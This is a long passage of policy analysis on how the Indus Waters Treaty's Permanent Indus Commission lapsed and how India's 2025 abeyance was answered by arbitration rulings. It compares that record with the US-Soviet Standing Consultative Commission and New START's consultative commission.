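It is unclear whether 2018 was the last season India covered or the first it missed. Newsweek Pakistan's *117th meeting of India-Pakistan Permanent Indus Commission concludes* attributes the halt to worsening relations. Pakistan raised the matter at each of the next three meetings, starting with the 116th (Pakistan Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *116th meeting of the India-Pakistan Permanent Indus Commission*, 2021). The accounts of those meetings do not mention India promising to resume.

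Meetings and data sharing therefore failed at different times. In the winter of 2016–17 the Commissioners were not meeting, but the flood arrangement was still in place for the next monsoon. In 2021 and 2022 they were meeting again, but without the flood warnings. The second situation was surely worse for people living beside the Chenab, even though the Commission appeared to be working better.

### What the Commission settled, and what it could not

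The Commission did much of the preparation for the two governments' 1978 agreement on Salal, a 690-megawatt plant on the Chenab. The Commissioners discussed the plant in at least four meetings between 1974 and 1976 and worked out a list of questions about its outlets, spillways and intakes. The Commission had also reported five disputes to the governments in March 1967, mostly about the procedure for examining questions, and the governments took almost nine years to settle them.

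Dul Hasti is a better example of what the Commissioners could do by themselves. India notified Pakistan of this 780-megawatt plant, also on the Chenab, in July 1978. The Commissioners were discussing it by 1982 and resolved Pakistan's objections in 1990 or 1991 without involving ministers, experts or judges.

Afzal argues in *Indus Water Treaty Between Pakistan and India of 1960* that the Commissioners' decisions have usually been political and that they have never solved a major conflict. The second claim is too strong, because they resolved the dispute over Dul Hasti, a plant larger than Salal and more than twice the size of Kishenganga. But Afzal is right that the most bitterly contested cases were taken outside the Commission.

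The first was Baglihar, a 900-megawatt plant. India notified Pakistan of the plant in May 1992, and Pakistan objected that August, partly because of how much water the plant could store to meet changes in demand. The Commissioners still had not agreed more than twelve years later, when Pakistan asked for a Neutral Expert in January 2005. The World Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte that May. His decision of February 2007 allowed the plant but cut this storage from 37.5 million to 32.56 million cubic metres.

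The outside decision seems to have helped the Commission. Shortly afterwards, according to the court, the Commissioners resolved their questions about three more Indian plants, Nimoo Bazgo, Chutak and Uri-II. The court does not say why, but a plausible reason is that both sides now had a fair idea of what an expert would decide, so they had less to gain from holding out.

The dispute over India's Kishenganga hydroelectric plant had a less positive effect. India notified Pakistan of the plant in June 1994, the Commissioners were discussing it by 2002, and Pakistan later took the dispute to a Court of Arbitration. The court ruled in 2013 that India could divert water from one tributary of the Jhelum to another to generate power, but had to leave a minimum flow in the first. Pakistan has asked since 2014 for a tour of the site to check the arrangements for this flow. Shah testified in 2024 that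 India had still not arranged one. By 2016 the two countries were also disputing the plant's design again.

The Commission never settled a dispute from the 1980s over whether the treaty covered the Tulbul project, an Indian barrage on the Jhelum. India suspended work on the barrage in 1987. The question was still open in 2016, when the Indian government, looking for ways to press Pakistan after the Uri attack, put the project under review.

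### Engineers, or a treaty not worth breaking

One explanation for the Commission's long life is that engineers on both sides treated its work as routine and kept it apart from politics. NDTV (2022) reported that the talks had survived the freeze in relations because both countries saw them as mandatory. The Kargil meeting and the meetings of 1974 to 1976 fit this explanation well. The habit of meeting just before the report was due also fits, since a deadline gives officials a reason to meet however bad relations are.

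The other explanation is that neither government had much reason to break the treaty, or much ability to hurt the other by doing so. Rao's 1965 speech is strong evidence for this. Ministers made the decision to keep paying, and they weighed irrigation, India's standing with the World Bank and how little damage withholding the money would do. At the start of the debate, one member had objected that the subject was political and that an irrigation minister should not be handling it.

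India had little ability to interfere with the western rivers for decades afterwards. According to figures Pakistan gave the court, the plants India has completed on these rivers since 1960 have about 64 million cubic metres of usable storage. This equals a little over four hours of the three rivers' average flow. The same storage could hold back the rivers for longer in winter, when they are low. Afzal calculates that India could dry up the Chenab for about 26 days by emptying the Baglihar reservoir and refilling it between November and January. But Baglihar did not exist during any of the three wars, and India could have done very little to the western rivers in 1965 or 1971.

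The second explanation seems stronger for the treaty, but it doesn't fully explain the Commission. A government can skip a meeting with almost no consequence and without interfering with a river, yet the Commissioners met during Kargil and again in 2002. The routine of meeting probably mattered in those years, when no minister seems to have tried to stop it. It didn't protect the Commission in 2016, when a single meeting in New Delhi was enough to halt its work.

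India still had a use for the treaty at that point. It requested a Neutral Expert on Kishenganga and Ratle only eight days after it suspended the Commissioners' meetings, so it had good reason to return to the Commission before the year ended.

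## The suspension of the treaty since 2025, and what India and Pakistan still exchange

India suspended the Commission's meetings in 2016 but returned within six months. The Commissioners did not meet again after May 2022, although neither government announced a break. By the time India put the treaty in abeyance on 23 April 2025, they had gone all of 2023 and 2024 without a meeting. Counting by reporting years is more lenient, but they had still missed two in a row, because the May 2022 meeting covers only the year to March 2023.

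### How the meetings lapsed

The most likely cause is the litigation over the Kishenganga and Ratle plants. In October 2022, before the next annual meeting was due, the World Bank appointed the Neutral Expert and the chairman of the Court of Arbitration. India wrote to the Bank that December to object to the court, according to the Court of Arbitration's *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (2025). In 2023 India sent Pakistan its first notice seeking to modify the treaty.

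*Purported "Abeyance" of the Indus Waters Treaty* (Naweed and Khanum, 2025), a brief for a Pakistani think tank, lists among India's complaints that the simultaneous proceedings put Pakistan in material breach of the treaty. A government that believed this would have had little interest in a routine meeting of engineers. But this is an inference from the timing, and neither government seems to have cited the litigation as its reason for not meeting.

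India sent a second notice in 2024 and, by Naweed and Khanum's count, a third in 2025. It wanted the two governments to negotiate directly. Pakistan replied that India should first raise its concerns in the Commission and say which provisions it wanted to change. Asking India to name the provisions was reasonable, since Pakistan depends on the treaty and didn't know how much of it India hoped to reopen. Pakistan had a weaker case for going through the Commission first, because the Commission wasn't meeting and the Commissioners have no power to amend the treaty's main articles.

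The scheduled exchange of data also seems to have failed before the suspension. Pakistan's Commissioner, Syed Muhammad Mehar Ali Shah, told a seminar in Islamabad on 30 June 2026 that monthly data from India had been outstanding since August 2023 (Peoples' Review, *Escalating Indo-Pakistan water dispute*, 2026). India put the treaty in abeyance about twenty months after that date. This is only Pakistan's account, but it fits the missed meetings and the lack of tours.

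India was still filing arguments with the Neutral Expert in June 2024, so it had not yet given up on the whole treaty. On 7 January 2025 the expert ruled, as India wanted, that he could decide the questions it had put to him. India put the treaty in abeyance fifteen weeks later, so a legal defeat can't have been the immediate trigger.

### Pahalgam and the abeyance decision

India gave two somewhat different explanations for the abeyance. In announcing it on 23 April 2025, India's foreign secretary stated only the condition about cross-border terrorism. On 24 April the senior official in India's water ministry wrote to the equivalent official in Pakistan. In the letter, which the court reproduced, the Indian official first cited India's earlier notices and changes in population and energy needs, then raised terrorism and accused Pakistan of breaching the treaty by refusing to negotiate. The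 letter set no condition for ending the abeyance.

Pakistan told the court that India was using the attack to force it to renegotiate the treaty. The letter supports this view, though the official may have seen no need to repeat a condition that the foreign secretary had announced the day before.

India and Pakistan then exchanged military strikes from 6 to 10 May. Pakistan's water ministry replied to the Indian letter on 8 May. It wrote that abeyance had no meaning in international law, and offered to help set up a Court of Arbitration urgently if India wanted to pursue its complaints. India had not answered by 11 June.

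Pakistan also reported two episodes of unusual flow on the Chenab, one at the start of May and the other from the end of May into June. It told the court that India had almost certainly emptied and refilled the Baglihar reservoir. This explanation is plausible, because Ranjan reports that India flushed sediment from the Baglihar, Salal and Dul Hasti reservoirs after the suspension. Pakistan alleged that India meant to cause harm, but that is less clear, because operators also flush reservoirs to recover storage space.

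Shah wrote to India's Commissioner on 27 May 2025 asking for an explanation. By the end of June 2026 he had written four times about the Chenab, most recently the night before the Islamabad seminar, and had received no reply. He did not claim to know what had caused the fluctuations. He complained that without India's operating data, Pakistan had to guess whether a change in the river was natural or came from an Indian dam. India could have resolved much of this with a short letter giving the dates it had opened the gates.

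India still sent Pakistan some flood warnings, but through its High Commission in Islamabad instead of the Permanent Indus Commission. The first, sent on 24 August 2025 during severe monsoon flooding, warned of a possible flood on the Tawi, a tributary of the Chenab. More warnings followed in the next few days. India described them as humanitarian. Pakistan's foreign ministry acknowledged the first warning but objected that India should have sent it through the Permanent Indus Commission.

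### The position at the end of 2026

India's position has hardened since then. Its home minister, Amit Shah, has said the treaty will never be restored, and in August 2026 its president told the nation the suspension was in the interest of Indian farmers. The same month, Pakistan's prime minister called every drop of water a red line, according to Ranjan. At least four rounds of unofficial talks have taken place since the fighting, the latest in Colombo in June 2026. India's foreign secretary said such events had little value, and a Pakistani official claimed to know nothing about them.

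India has also sped up construction on the Chenab, including at Ratle and at Pakal Dul, a 1,000-megawatt plant. But it can't use much more of the western rivers' water until it has built reservoirs to hold it, according to Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* (2026). Diverting a river takes years of construction, so data was the most useful thing India could withhold immediately, and doing so cost nothing.

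The table scores the Commission on the four measures of survival, just before the abeyance and at the end of 2026.

| Measure | Just before 23 April 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Still in force | Yes, and neither government denied it | Yes, according to the court; India regards the treaty as suspended |
| Still meets | No, not since May 2022 | No |
| Data still flow | Largely not from India since August 2023, according to Pakistan | Pakistan says it still sends data and gets none back; India sent some flood warnings through diplomats in 2025 |
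| Still settles questions | No sign of it; outside bodies had the main dispute | No; Pakistan's letters go unanswered |

On this evidence, the Commission had already failed on three of the four measures before the Pahalgam attack. The suspension still mattered, because the Indian Commissioner was at least writing letters in May 2024, and India had not yet ruled out another meeting.

### India's case and Pakistan's

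India has not argued its case before the court, so the court had to reconstruct India's arguments from the letter of 24 April and from officials' speeches. The court ruled on these arguments on 31 August 2026, and ThePrint reports its reasons in detail.

India's main public argument is that it signed the treaty in a spirit of goodwill, which the preamble mentions, and that Pakistan has betrayed this goodwill by sponsoring terrorism for decades. India also says that poor security has kept it from fully using its rights on the rivers. The first argument has moral force if the accusation is true, since few governments would want to keep doing favours for a neighbour they held responsible for killing their citizens. But the treaty deals only with water, and the court held that terrorism would not be a material breach of it even if India's allegations were true. The court also found no evidence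 that attacks had stopped India from building power plants on the western rivers, where it has built many.

India's second argument is that circumstances have changed. International law lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but the test is very strict. Naweed and Khanum write that the International Court of Justice has never accepted such a plea. The Court of Arbitration rejected India's examples because the changes were foreseeable in 1960, were not central to the bargain, or did not radically alter India's obligations.

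This seems right for population growth, which any negotiator in 1960 would have expected. Climate change is a better example for India. Ranjan cites a study which found a net loss of about a quarter of the basin's permanent snow and ice cover between 2001 and 2021. That is a good reason to revise a river-sharing treaty, but it does little to justify suspending one, because both countries would need more river data as the ice disappears.

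India also complains that Pakistan challenges nearly every project India proposes. The court answered that the treaty gives Pakistan a right to object, and that nothing in the Commission's record showed a breach. Still, this is probably India's strongest practical complaint, given how long the Ratle dispute has lasted. A deadline for the Commissioners to deal with objections would be the natural remedy, but India could get one only if Pakistan agreed to amend the treaty.

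Pakistan's case rests mainly on the rule that the treaty continues until both governments replace it. Pakistan also argues that India should have taken any complaint through the treaty's own dispute procedure. It draws on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main international agreement on how treaties work and end. Pakistan signed the Convention but did not ratify it, and India never signed, so neither country is a party. But tribunals often use its principles anyway, and the Indus treaty allows the court to apply customary international law where necessary.

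Pakistan also had to address two other defences that India might have raised. The first was that the abeyance was a countermeasure, since a state may sometimes withhold what it owes another state to make that state stop a wrongful act. A countermeasure must be proportionate and reversible, and the court found that the abeyance did not meet these conditions. The second was armed conflict, which can affect treaties. The court held that no such conflict existed in August 2026, and that this kind of treaty would continue during one anyway.

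Overall, Pakistan has much the better legal argument, but its own conduct has not been entirely consistent with it. The Express Tribune noted that in 2025 Pakistan threatened to abandon the Simla accord, its 1972 peace agreement with India, which makes it hard for Pakistan to insist that the Indus treaty is binding whatever happens.

### The Court of Arbitration's rulings

In its first ruling after the suspension, on 27 June 2025, the court decided only that India's announcement could not stop proceedings that were already under way. It noted that the treaty has no provision for one party to put it in abeyance, but expressly left open whether India might have a lawful ground for suspending it. Some reports suggested a broader ruling. Dawn's *India’s ‘abeyance’ claim has no standing under treaty law* (2026), for example, describes the court as holding that India could not unilaterally put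 the treaty in abeyance.

The judges reasoned that a court's authority depends on the situation when a case begins, and Pakistan had filed this one in August 2016. They quoted a 1972 judgment in another case between India and Pakistan, in which the International Court of Justice explained that clauses on settling disputes would be worthless if a government could escape a court by declaring a treaty suspended.

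On 8 August 2025 the court interpreted the treaty's design rules. It held that India must generally let the western rivers flow to Pakistan, and that the exceptions, including the one for hydroelectric power, must be read strictly. It also set out how this affects a dam's outlets, spillways and intakes. Only Pakistan had appeared, so the court took steps to test Pakistan's claims, such as questioning its representatives and asking for further written arguments, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration.

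The ruling of 15 May 2026 dealt with pondage, the water that a plant may hold back to meet peaks in demand. A designer can justify more pondage by assuming that the plant will have bigger turbines or run mostly at peak hours. The court held that India must use realistic projections that match how the plant will actually operate, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026). Scroll's *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) reports that India called the ruling null and void.

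By then Pakistan had also asked for a ruling on whether the treaty was still in force, and for India to stop certain work at Ratle. Once India had poured the concrete, a finding that the design broke the treaty would have little effect. The Neutral Expert was still examining the design, but only a Court of Arbitration could order India to wait, as the Court's *Procedural Order No. 22* (2026) explains.

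The court granted most of this on 31 August 2026. It confirmed that the treaty remains in force and barred India from pouring concrete for the Ratle dam wall and power intake above certain levels until 90 days after the Neutral Expert's final decision. Arab News reports that this decision is due in July 2027, so the limits should last until about October of that year. India must also tell Pakistan, the court and the expert about any change to its construction schedule. The court refused two of Pakistan's other requests as unnecessary.

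India rejected the ruling the same day. It objects to the court itself, which it says the World Bank set up in breach of the treaty, so it has rejected every ruling, whatever the subject. It also maintains that the court has no authority over a sovereign decision. The court replied that no rule lets a state suspend a treaty by appealing to its sovereignty.

### What a ruling can do for an empty commission

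A ruling can settle the first measure of survival, at least in law. The treaty lets either country start a case on its own and makes the award final and binding on both. (ThePrint states that awards bind only when both countries agree to the tribunal, which does not match the treaty's text.) The August ruling makes it much harder for India to argue, ten or twenty years from now, that the treaty has lapsed from disuse.

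Pakistan can also use a ruling diplomatically. In September 2026 it circulated a letter to the UN Security Council citing the ruling, and India dismissed the letter at a press briefing. Naho Mirumachi, a professor of environmental politics at King's College London, told Business Standard that the ruling carries diplomatic weight. Uttam Kumar Sinha, of an Indian defence institute, thought the benefit was mainly international sympathy, which can bring Pakistan aid and the support of larger powers. Neither diplomatic weight nor sympathy is likely to change India's policy soon.

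The court can't supply the missing Commissioner or India's river readings. Pakistan did not ask it to order a meeting, and such an order would probably have achieved little. The court's order about the Ratle construction schedule is meant to restore a small part of the information that the two Commissioners should exchange, and even this depends on India sending a letter. India used to share updates to the schedule voluntarily, but had stopped.

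The rulings might even make it harder for India to return. The decisions of August 2025 and May 2026 interpret the design rules strictly and bind later courts and experts. If India's Commissioner came back, Pakistan's would presumably cite them in every discussion of a dam, and India would have to either accept the rulings of a court it calls illegal or begin by disputing them. The Baglihar decision of 2007 seems to have had the opposite effect, but it came from an expert whose authority both countries accepted, and it gave each country part of what it wanted.

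Pakistan still had reason to go to court, since the Commission had stopped meeting before any of these rulings and Pakistan had few other options. But litigation is a poor substitute for a commission, because it decides who is right but doesn't get the two countries to exchange the next month's data.

### The channels that stayed open

India and Pakistan kept at least three other channels working through the same crisis. The first is a yearly exchange of lists of nuclear installations, under a 1988 agreement that forbids each country to attack the other's. On 1 January 2026, officials in Islamabad and New Delhi handed the lists to each other's diplomats at the same time, according to *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026)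 counts this as the 35th consecutive exchange. This unbroken record, which the Commission cannot match, includes exchanges in January 2002, when the two armies faced each other along the border, and in January 2009, a few weeks after the Mumbai attacks.

The second channel is an exchange of prisoner lists every 1 January and 1 July under a 2008 agreement. The July 2025 exchange came less than eight weeks after the ceasefire. Pakistan listed 246 Indian prisoners, most of them fishermen, and India listed 463 Pakistani prisoners, according to Dawn's *Pakistan, India swap lists of prisoners* (2025). Syed's *Pakistan, India swap lists of nuclear sites, prisoners* (2026) reports another exchange in January 2026, and the governments exchanged lists again that July. Yousaf (2026) describes the agreement as one of the few between the two countries that still function.

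The third is a hotline between the two armies' directors general of military operations. On the afternoon of 10 May 2025, the Pakistani director called his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. Indian time. They spoke again two days later. The United States had also pressed both governments to stop, and the two sides disagree about how much that pressure mattered, but the officers still needed a direct line to set the time. The hotline had not prevented the fighting. Its use in 2026 is harder to assess than the exchange of lists, because the armies do not publish a record of their calls.

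The narrowness and low cost of these channels can't explain much of their survival, though their symmetry might. Monthly river data are also narrow in scope, and they are cheap to provide because India has to measure its rivers anyway to run its own dams, yet India no longer sends them.

Symmetry explains more of why these exchanges continue. Both countries have reactors that the other could bomb, and each army needs a way to reach the other if it wants to stop shooting. The prisoner numbers are less equal, since India listed 439 and Pakistan 250 in July 2026, according to official figures in News On AIR's *India and Pakistan Exchange Lists of Prisoners* (2026). But each government has citizens in the other's jails, and would probably not receive the other's list if it withheld its own.

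The exchange of river data works differently, because India is upstream and needs few of Pakistan's readings. Pakistan says it has kept sending its data throughout the abeyance, but India has not resumed sending its own.

The way the lists are exchanged probably helps as well. Both sides hand them over simultaneously, so neither has to go first. The date is public, so journalists would notice a missing list the same day. A month's river readings can lawfully arrive three months later, and India's apparently stopped without much public attention. Diplomats who already live in the other capital hand over the lists, whereas a Commission meeting requires visas and a visiting delegation, which a government may not want its voters to see soon after an attack.

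A less flattering explanation is that the lists require very little of either government. Neither has to release the prisoners it lists. Pakistan held slightly more Indians in July 2026 than a year earlier, and it was still asking India to send home 97 inmates. The nuclear lists leave nothing to negotiate. These exchanges happen on schedule and pass on information, but they don't settle disputes, which is the hardest part of the Commission's work.

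Another difference is that India has been trying to change the Indus treaty since 2023 but has no similar quarrel with the agreements on nuclear sites or prisoners. This is hard to separate from symmetry, because India's discontent comes largely from being the upstream country in a treaty that restricts what it may build. Three surviving channels are too few to show which feature matters most. But hostility alone is unlikely to have stopped the Commission, since the two governments were exchanging lists on schedule while Shah's letters went unanswered.

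## American and Russian commissions on arms control and naval incidents

The exchanges that India and Pakistan kept up after 2025 were mostly ones that both sides needed. The United States and the Soviet Union were more evenly matched, since each had thousands of nuclear weapons and a navy whose ships regularly met the other's at sea. One would expect their standing arrangements to have held up better, and some did for decades. But Russia stopped attending the newest and most elaborate body in 2022, and the treaty behind it has since expired.

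### The Standing Consultative Commission

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create a standing commission before they had an arms agreement for it to supervise. In their first talks on strategic arms, in November and December 1969, the United States proposed a permanent body to handle problems in carrying out a future agreement, and the Soviet Union accepted. This account comes from a State Department report printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

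The commission's legal basis was Article XIII of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972, which restricted defences against long-range missiles. The US and Soviet governments set it up that December in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1972), and also made it responsible for an interim agreement on offensive missiles and a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war.

Each government appointed a Commissioner and a Deputy Commissioner, with as many advisers as it wanted. The Commissioners had to hold at least two sessions a year, and an extra one "as soon as possible, following reasonable notice" if either of them asked. The sessions took place in Geneva, so neither country had to receive the other's delegation while relations were bad.

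As on the Indus Commission, the Commissioners took turns presiding, each side paid its own costs, and neither could outvote the other. But the ABM Treaty provided no outside expert or court, so when the Commissioners failed to agree, they could only refer the question back to their governments.

The rules also kept the proceedings private unless both Commissioners agreed to publish them. Robert Buchheim, the American Commissioner, told senators in 1979 that this had made the exchanges unusually candid. His predecessor, Sidney Graybeal, said it also let the two sides clear up an ambiguous activity before outsiders declared it a violation. Graybeal added that the rule didn't bind the governments. During the negotiations, the American side had made clear that no Commissioner could veto a decision by Washington to publish.

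The commission handled fairly little data. Under Article XIII, each side was to provide information "on a voluntary basis", and what they regularly exchanged was mainly notices about weapons they had dismantled or replaced. The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), signed in June 1979, would have added an agreed database of missile launchers and bombers in ten categories, updated at every regular session, but the Senate never approved the treaty.

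### From the October war to Afghanistan

The commission faced its first test within months. Its second session ran from 25 September to 16 November 1973, according to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976). On 6 October Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and on 25 October the United States put its forces worldwide on alert because it feared that Soviet troops would intervene. The session continued for another three weeks, and by June 1974 the Commissioners had completed two detailed protocols on dismantling and replacing weapons. The dates don't show whether the Commissioners met on the tensest days, but the crisis evidently didn't stop their work.

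They were also good at establishing facts. In 1973 American intelligence detected unfamiliar silos at Soviet missile sites. If the silos were for missiles, they would have broken the interim agreement. The Soviets explained that they were launch-control bunkers. Bunn (1990), in *The ABM Treaty and National Security*, adds that the Soviets eventually laid out pieces of the new facilities where American satellites could see them. The United States closed the matter in early 1977.

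In another case, the United States suspected that the Soviet Union was testing air-defence radars against long-range missiles, which the ABM Treaty prohibited. The activity stopped soon after the Americans raised it, and in 1978 the two sides agreed on what counted as such a test. At one point the United States used its right to request a special session, and the Soviet side agreed without difficulty. This was probably the short session of January and February 1975, which fell outside the usual spring and autumn schedule.

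The commission was less useful where the negotiators had not agreed on a rule. The interim agreement barred both sides from converting silos for light missiles to hold heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation refused to define "heavy", so the United States announced its own definition on the last day of the talks. When the Soviet Union later deployed the SS-19, a much larger missile than the light ones it replaced, the United States complained in the commission, but the Commissioners had no agreed standard to apply.

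Graybeal and Buchheim had reason to praise a body they had led, especially when testifying as the Senate considered SALT II. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating*, published during Ronald Reagan's presidency, gives their account some support. It reports that before Reagan took office, the Soviets had either adequately explained the practices Washington challenged or stopped them.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended any chance that the Senate would soon approve SALT II, but it doesn't seem to have stopped the commission. The Commissioners had held 15 sessions by August 1979, and they closed their 55th in August 1997, as Disarmament Diplomacy's *ABM Treaty Demarcation Agreement* (1997) records. That makes 40 sessions in 18 years, or 2.2 a year, compared with about 2.4 a year before the invasion. The average could hide a missed session in 1980, but not a long break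 like those in the Indus Commission's later record.

### The compliance quarrels of the 1980s

The Reagan administration kept attending the commission's meetings while publicly accusing the Soviet Union of cheating. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, finds that the commission produced no signed agreements in Reagan's first term, and blames an unwillingness to use it rather than any fault in its procedures. In the dispute over the SS-25 missile, for example, the United States argued that the missile was a second new type, when SALT II allowed only one, and insisted that the Soviets end the programme. The Soviets called it a permitted update of an older missile but did not provide the weights that might have proved it.

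The commission still met in the mid-1980s, but it settled very little. By March 1985 there was "considerable sentiment" in the administration for scrapping it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, claimed that year that it had "failed to resolve any significant compliance issue". Yet in a December report to Congress, quoted in the US State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan said the commission had been used for "extensive exchanges" on Soviet noncompliance.

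The most serious dispute concerned a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which American intelligence discovered in mid-1983. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, and the Krasnoyarsk radar was about 740 kilometres from the nearest border. The United States raised the issue in the commission that autumn. The Soviet side replied that the radar was for tracking spacecraft, and repeated this claim for years.

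Some American officials wanted to go further. A White House paper in the US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988* discusses whether to declare the radar a material breach, which could have justified suspending or ending the treaty. The United States would have done so at the treaty's third five-year review, due by October 1987. The two sides did not complete that review until 1988, and it ended in disagreement over the radar.

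Mikhail Gorbachev had halted construction by then, and in September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to dismantle the radar. He admitted the violation a month later. Foreign ministers resolved the dispute, much as the Indian and Pakistani governments had settled the design of the Salal dam in 1978. Bunn argues that if Washington had repudiated the treaty, the Soviets would have had no incentive to take the radar down. This seems right, though it supports keeping the treaty more than it supports the commission.

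Bunn does credit the commission with a smaller success. In 1987 parts of two dismantled missile-defence radars turned up near a factory in Gomel, now in Belarus, and the United States called this an illegal deployment. The Soviets let an American team inspect the parts, then destroyed them under procedures the two sides agreed in December 1988. But by then Gorbachev was making concessions in many areas, so better relations probably mattered more than the commission.

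Weinberger's verdict is therefore unfair to the commission's record in the 1970s but close to right about the early 1980s. Such a commission could resolve a misunderstanding if both governments wanted to. When one had built an illegal radar and the other saw political value in exposing it, the Commissioners could do little except keep talking.

Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine took the Soviet Union's place in the commission from 1993. The United States lawfully ended the commission's parent treaty, the ABM Treaty, by withdrawing from it. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. The treaty's exit clause, which the Indus treaty lacks, made withdrawal easy.

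### New START's commission and its data

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START), which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, limited the long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia could deploy. It created a Bilateral Consultative Commission, which also had to meet at least twice a year. But its members had far more data to work with. Each side gave the other figures on its missiles, launchers and bombers every six months, assigned every missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier, and notified the other when one moved or changed status. Each also admitted the other's inspectors to its bases.

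By 1 February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, nearly six a day over twelve years. The commission had met 19 times, five fewer than if it had met twice a year. Meeting twice a year from 2011 to 2019 would account for 18 of those meetings, so most of the shortfall probably dates from the pandemic.

The United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections in March 2020. While they were discussing how to resume, Washington gave notice that it planned to carry one out, and on 8 August 2022 Russia announced that it would prohibit them. Russia complained that its own inspectors could not get equal access to American sites. The commission existed to solve practical problems like this one, and the two sides scheduled a session in Cairo for late November. It would have been the first in a year, according to Arms Control Today's *Understanding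 the Dispute Over New START*.

Russia postponed the commission's meeting a day before it was due to start. Arms Control Today's *Russia Suspends New START* quotes the Russian explanation that the decision came "at the political level". New START's protocol required a session within 45 days of the requested date, but Russia refused to set a new date because of American rhetoric and actions over the war in Ukraine.

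New START's 45-day deadline, which has no equivalent in the Indus treaty, didn't produce a meeting, but it made the breach easy to prove. By early February 2023 the United States had formally found Russia in violation of New START.

Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START, but the practical effects came later. Mallory Stewart, a senior State Department official, said on 27 February that notifications were still arriving, according to ExchangeMonitor's *US still waiting for Russia to explain what Moscow's suspension of last* (2023). Putin signed the suspension law the next day. On 28 March Washington confirmed that Russia had stopped the data exchanges and the notifications, Arms Control Today's *World Faults Russia's New START Suspension* reports.

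The United States waited until 1 June to announce that it would stop sending Russia data on the status and location of its missiles and launchers. It also withheld telemetry, the readings a missile transmits during a test flight. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) calls these steps lawful countermeasures and Russia's suspension legally invalid. Meduza's *U.S. announces countermeasures in response to Russia's violation of New START* (2023) reports that Washington promised to reverse them if Russia returned to compliance.

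The argument for retaliating was that Russia would otherwise have received American data for nothing, with no reason to resume sending its own. But retaliation ended what remained of the exchange, and it doesn't seem to have worked as pressure. The United States also proposed talks on nuclear risks without preconditions that June, but by late November Russia had shown no sign of accepting, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future*.

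New START expired on 5 February 2026, and its commission ended with it. In September 2025 Putin had offered to keep observing the treaty's main limits informally for a year. Donald Trump called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Trump wanted a new treaty instead, and American officials said they also wanted to deal with Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and the growth of China's arsenal. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said on 11 February that Russia would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did.

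Little has happened since. In early February negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed a six-month understanding to keep to the limits. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed the discussion, but American officials did not. Six months after the expiry, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source who said there was no dialogue at all and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. In late September Peskov said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

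Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A joint statement by three leaders is welcome, but it provides much less than a standing commission whose two delegations must meet every six months.

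### Russia's suspension and India's

Russia's suspension of New START resembles India's decision to hold the Indus Waters Treaty in abeyance. Neither treaty has a clause that allows one side to suspend it. Both governments tied the commission's work to a conflict outside its subject, Russia to the war in Ukraine and India to terrorism. Both commissions were already failing, having stopped meeting before the suspensions were announced.

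Each government probably also had complaints about its treaty. India wanted to renegotiate the terms, and Russia objected to how the United States had converted some of its weapons so that they no longer counted under New START. It is hard to tell how much these complaints mattered. Russia's stated reasons for refusing a new date for the Cairo session were about Ukraine, and if it had mainly wanted to argue about conversions, it would have had good reason to attend.

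The United States could withhold its own data in return, but New START gave it no court to go to. Pakistan, which had little to withhold, could go to a Court of Arbitration. Russia also had the advantage that New START would expire in less than three years, while India's obligations have no end date.

The Russian case also weakens the idea that equal obligations are enough to protect an exchange. New START required the same data from both countries, but the United States may have needed the exchange more. Graybeal told the senators in 1979 that secrecy was a national asset for the Soviets and that they expected something in return for giving any of it up. Much about American forces is public anyway, through budgets and congressional hearings, so Russia probably lost less when the data stopped.

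Washington's stated policy was to keep arms control separate from other disputes. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, offered to discuss strategic arms at any time, "irrespective of anything else going on in the world". But the United States was arming Ukraine, and a Russian official might reasonably have asked why Russia should show its missile bases to a country that was helping to kill Russian soldiers. The usual answer is that nuclear accidents are most dangerous when relations are at their worst. Russia seems to have accepted that argument for launch notifications, but not for inspections or data exchanges.

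### Launch notices and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The launch notices travel through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union created under a 1987 agreement and opened in 1988. These permanently staffed offices, one in the State Department and the other in the Russian defence ministry, pass formal notices between the two governments. Most of New START's notifications went through them. Their representatives are supposed to meet at least once a year, but the Centers do not judge compliance or settle disputes.

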